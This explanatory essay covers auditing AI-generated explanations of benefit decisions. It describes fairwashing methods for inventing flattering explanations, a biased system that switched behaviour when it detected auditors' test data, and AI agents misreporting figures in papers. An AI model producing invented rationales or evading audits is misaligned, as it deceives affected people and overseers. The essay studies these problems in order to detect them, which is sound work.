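The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for an earlier report in May 2026, so providers sometimes cooperate, but they can also refuse.

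A local auditor checking one housing refusal is unlikely to get an invitation like METR's. The office could negotiate access to the reasoning traces of disputed decisions before signing a contract with a provider. If no provider agreed, it could run an open-weight model and keep the traces itself.

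## Checking that the levels agree

An auditor who approves the detailed account of a decision hasn't necessarily approved the letter the claimant received, so someone also has to compare the two.

### What agreement means

A user-level and an audit-level explanation agree if they meet two conditions:

- The audit-level explanation contradicts nothing in the user-level one.
- No decisive step appears only in the audit-level explanation.

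Like the rule for writing explanations, the condition about decisive steps should cover only steps where the evidence allowed a different answer. In the housing case, that means the office's assumption that the claimant's overtime was recurring. Her original letter contradicts nothing on the auditor's page, but it leaves out this assumption, so the two accounts don't agree. The rewritten letter includes the assumption and agrees with the page.

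Agreement does not establish faithfulness, because two matching accounts can both be wrong about what produced the decision. Suppose the housing model had refused the claim because of the claimant's postcode and then written the rationale about overtime. The rewritten letter and the auditor's page would still agree, since both would repeat the false reason. A contradiction is more informative because it proves that at least one account is wrong.

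### The argument for a shared record

A public body may send thousands of letters, and checking each one separately would be expensive. A shared record seems to offer a cheaper way:

1. The system generates every level of explanation from one record.
2. The generator adds nothing to what the record contains.
3. The record shows what produced the decision.
4. So an auditor who checks the detailed explanation has in effect checked the short one too.

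The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because a generator that adds nothing can still leave something out, as the claimant's original letter did. An auditor could have checked all six steps without discovering the omission. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the generator keeps every decisive step that the evidence left open. An office can build that requirement into its software, but the three stated premises are harder to guarantee.

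### Explanations invented for one reader

A claimant who can't see the record has to trust that her letter came from it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that she can't detect an invented explanation if it is the only one she has. They compare an online service to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them some other reason. A service can do this automatically:

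1. It makes the real decision, using a forbidden feature such as age.
2. It invents another rule that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same result for this person.
3. It sends her an explanation of the invented rule.

The explanation will pass if she checks that it fits her details and matches the decision. Suitable rules are easy to find because, for a yes-or-no decision, half of all possible rules that ignore the forbidden feature give the required answer for any one person.

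The deception does leave evidence. If a service uses a forbidden feature, there must be at least two possible applicants who differ only in forbidden features and get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained neural networks on German credit data and swapped four sensitive features (employment, sex and status, age, and being a foreigner) between real customer profiles. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases. At that rate, a tester would need about 107 pairs for a 99 per cent chance of finding an incoherent one, since 0.9575^107 is just under 0.01. The paper gives 160, which is more than its percentage implies. Either number is too many for one applicant to test, and a service could block anyone who sent that many queries.

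Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program that finds flattering explanations for an unfair model. It searches for short lists of if-then rules with a low score on this formula:

> score = (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of the model's decisions that the list fails to reproduce. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The user sets β to weight fairness and λ to penalise long lists.

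One model predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Among the people who were to receive an explanation, the gap between men and women in its predictions was 13 percentage points. The program found a rule list that reproduced 90.8 per cent of the model's decisions with a gap of only 5.8 points, so a company could have presented the list as a reasonably accurate account of the model and made the model look much fairer than it was. Finding lists that looked fair to individuals was even easier. For each of the 2,634 rejected women, the program found a list that gave her the same result and had no gap among people similar to her.

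The list for the whole group gives the wrong result for about one person in eleven, and any of those people could expose the error. If an explanation is written for one woman, she could find such a flaw only by comparing it with someone else's.

A benefits office has less freedom to invent rules because the real ones are public, so it couldn't tell the housing claimant that the limit was 1,500. But it could hide a forbidden reason in a step that requires judgement, for example by treating overtime as recurring for some groups of claimants but not others.

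### Defences against invented explanations

An auditor can ask the claimant for her letter and compare it with the record. This would show whether the office had told her and the auditor different things, but not whether the reason in the record was itself invented.

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested two lines of research, cryptographic proof and pooled observations, and researchers have since worked on both. A zero-knowledge proof lets an organisation prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (2025) applies such proofs to explanations of confidential models, and *FairZK* (2025) applies them to a model's fairness. In principle, a company could prove that it had computed an explanation from the model it really uses, though the proof wouldn't show that the explanation included everything the reader needed.

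People who pool their observations can find incoherent pairs that none of them would find alone, but some may submit false reports. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a single dishonest participant can make an unfair language model appear fair using reports that each look plausible. However, the participant must keep changing these reports to cancel out the honest ones. The proposed defence therefore compares each participant's reports with their own earlier ones and limits the influence of fabricated reports.

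Auditors can also check whether an explanation matches a model's decisions equally well for different groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, although any imperfect explanation will show some. It adds that no method eliminates the problem in general. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a biased system that switched to a harmless model when it recognised auditors' artificial test data. It also cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible if auditors rely on explanations produced after the decision and don't inspect the model. Auditors would therefore do better to test with realistic cases, and to examine the system directly if they can.

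### Whether the generator adds nothing

An honest office can also send out unsupported statements. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them, at 5.6 per cent, so an office can't assume a newer model will solve the problem.

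A generator can also make unsupported claims using only figures from the record. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 claims that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of these, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. For example, an agent might report the result of one run as the average of three. Adjusted for how the researchers chose their sample, such misplaced numbers made up about four-fifths of the unsupported claims.

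The hint tests and the remark missing from the housing record both cast doubt on whether the record shows what produced the decision. Most checks depend on the assumption that it does, because they compare an explanation with the record.

### Comparing sentences with the record

The most direct check is to follow the link from each sentence to its artefacts and read them. This shows whether the artefacts exist and support the sentence, but not whether the system used them or whether the record is complete.

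A program that only searches the record for the figures in a letter does this job badly. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported claims. In the housing record, the average without overtime and the second payslip are both 1,900, so the search would approve a letter that confused the two.

Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the label on its possible source, and tests whether nearby numbers would match just as well. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92 per cent). But the reviewers also found support for most of the claims it did not certify, so an office should have a person check those rather than treat them as false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the reviewers, accepted 95 per cent of the supported claims but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones.

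Re-running a calculation gives a firmer answer. Psychologists use software called statcheck to recalculate p-values, a common measure of statistical evidence, from the other figures in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. A related test, GRIM, looks for averages that are impossible given the number of items. For example, the average of three payslips in whole pounds must end in .00, .33 or .67, so a letter that gave the claimant's average as 2,060.50 must be wrong. Neither test can show that the calculation used the right payslips.

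Support is harder to test automatically. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks programs by how well they judge whether a document supports a statement. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported statements a program accepts and the share of unsupported ones it catches. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own checker on 29,320 statements, and it scored 79.5 per cent, accepting 81.9 per cent of the supported statements and catching 77.2 per cent of the unsupported ones. They sell the checker, but they fixed its design before the test and published its answers, and the best rival program has a nearly identical score.

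Suppose an office used a checker with these rates on 1,000 sentences, 30 of them unsupported:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 unsupported sentences | 23 | 7 |
| 970 supported sentences | 176 | 794 |

With the checker, under 1 per cent of accepted sentences would be unsupported, compared with 3 per cent without it. But a caseworker would have to review seven or eight false alarms for every real error, and might soon stop looking carefully.

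Programs with similar scores can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and a much cheaper model on 495 statements. Their balanced accuracy differed by no more than a percentage point, but Astra accepted 14 per cent of the unsupported statements and the cheaper model 23 per cent. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among eight models that checked citations. An office that mainly wants to keep unsupported sentences out of its letters should compare checkers on how often they accept unsupported statements.

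Some of the measured error may come from the tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a method for finding statements that human labellers may have marked wrongly, or that are too ambiguous to have one right answer.

Checkers also tend to miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise correct text. On summaries of full-length news articles, one model that judged each summary as a whole caught 21 of 57 faulty summaries. The checker from Hobbs and Hinson, which breaks a summary into parts, caught 33. An office should therefore check its letters sentence by sentence.

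### Changing the case

An auditor can change one artefact and rerun the rest of the decision. In the housing case, reversing the overtime assumption reverses the refusal, which proves that the recorded outcome depends on that assumption.

An auditor can test whether the record shows what produced the decision by running the whole system on changed evidence. For example, the auditor could add a letter in which the claimant's employer says the overtime won't happen again. If the system still refused the claim, its recorded reason, that "nothing says otherwise", would no longer explain the refusal. A language model's answer can vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to repeat the test several times.

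The same changed case can show how useful an explanation is to its reader. Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone can predict what the system would do in one case after reading an explanation of another. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes two measures. Generality measures how far the explanation helps people predict the system's behaviour on new cases, and precision measures whether their predictions are right.

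People can often guess an outcome without any explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two rounds. In the first, the predictor sees the original case, its outcome and the changed case. The second adds the explanation. Only the improvement between the rounds counts in the explanation's favour. The predictor can be a person or a language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both.

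A reader of the claimant's original letter would probably predict that the employer's letter makes no difference, because her average would still be 2,060. A reader of the rewritten letter would predict that the claim now succeeds. The rewritten letter would be the better explanation if the system accepted the claim, but if the system refused it, that letter would be misleading about how the system treats overtime, even though it matches the record.

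Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. If every claimant in a certain postcode also worked overtime, readers who believed overtime was the reason would predict the refusals correctly even if the system was using the postcode. The test also covers only the changes someone thought to try.

### Hashes and timestamps

An auditor can't rely on these checks if the office can change the record beforehand. A hash can reveal such a change. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character produces a different code. An auditor who has the original hash can recalculate it to see whether the record has changed. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, published a 64-character hash of their test data so that others could confirm they had the same file.

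A timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time. Someone outside the office should keep both, because otherwise the office could alter the record and replace the hash. The office could also print the hash on the claimant's letter, which would make it difficult to show the auditor a different record later.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the office stored it, but not that the record was complete or true at that point. The housing record would pass this check even though its rationale is mistaken. Adding later material to the original file would change its hash, so the office would also need to store additions separately, such as the average without overtime that the generator calculated after the refusal.

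### Checking a sample

An office that can't afford to have people check every letter can check a random sample. If 3 per cent of user-level explanations are unsupported, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is

> 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

An auditor who finds no unsupported letters in a sample of 100 has good evidence that the rate isn't much above 3 per cent, but it could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, a body that sends 50,000 letters a year would send about 1,500 unsupported ones. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need to find none in a sample of about 300.

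This assumes that the auditor recognises every unsupported explanation. With an automatic checker that catches only 77.2 per cent of them, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 100 falls to about 90 per cent.

A sample drawn from all letters can also miss a problem that affects only a few claims. If 2 per cent of refusals involve overtime and all of those letters are misleading, a sample of 100 will contain none of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100). An auditor who suspects a problem with overtime should take a separate sample of those claims. The auditor should also count letters that leave out a decisive assumption as failures. The claimant's original letter left one out, but would otherwise pass because everything it says is supported.

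### The checks applied to the housing claim

The table shows which checks would reveal the assumption missing from the claimant's original letter and which would reveal the unsaved remark that last year's payslips show no overtime.

| Check | Finds the hidden assumption? | Finds the unsaved remark? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the letter with the auditor's page | Yes | No |
| Follow the letter's links | Only if the checker continues from the average to the rationale | No |
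| Re-run the calculation | No | No |
| Test automatically for support | No | No |
| Change the rationale and re-run the decision | Yes | No |
| Ask readers to predict a changed case | Yes, if the case changes the overtime | No, but it may reveal that the system ignores such evidence |
| Compare the hash | No | No |

The original letter passes all the simplest checks because its figures are correct and the record supports them. A person who compares the letter with the auditor's page will notice at once that it omits the overtime, and a program that looks for missing decisive steps might also detect this.

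An auditor cannot recover the remark through any check. At most, an auditor could test the system on a similar claim whose file includes a year of payslips without overtime. If the system also refused that claim and again gave the reason "nothing says otherwise", the auditor would know that it disregards such evidence, but not whether it did so in this claimant's case.

Re-running her own claim from the record could even be misleading. The record does not include last year's payslips, so the system would have only the three recent ones. It might well refuse the claim again for the same stated reason, and this time nothing in its input would contradict that reason.
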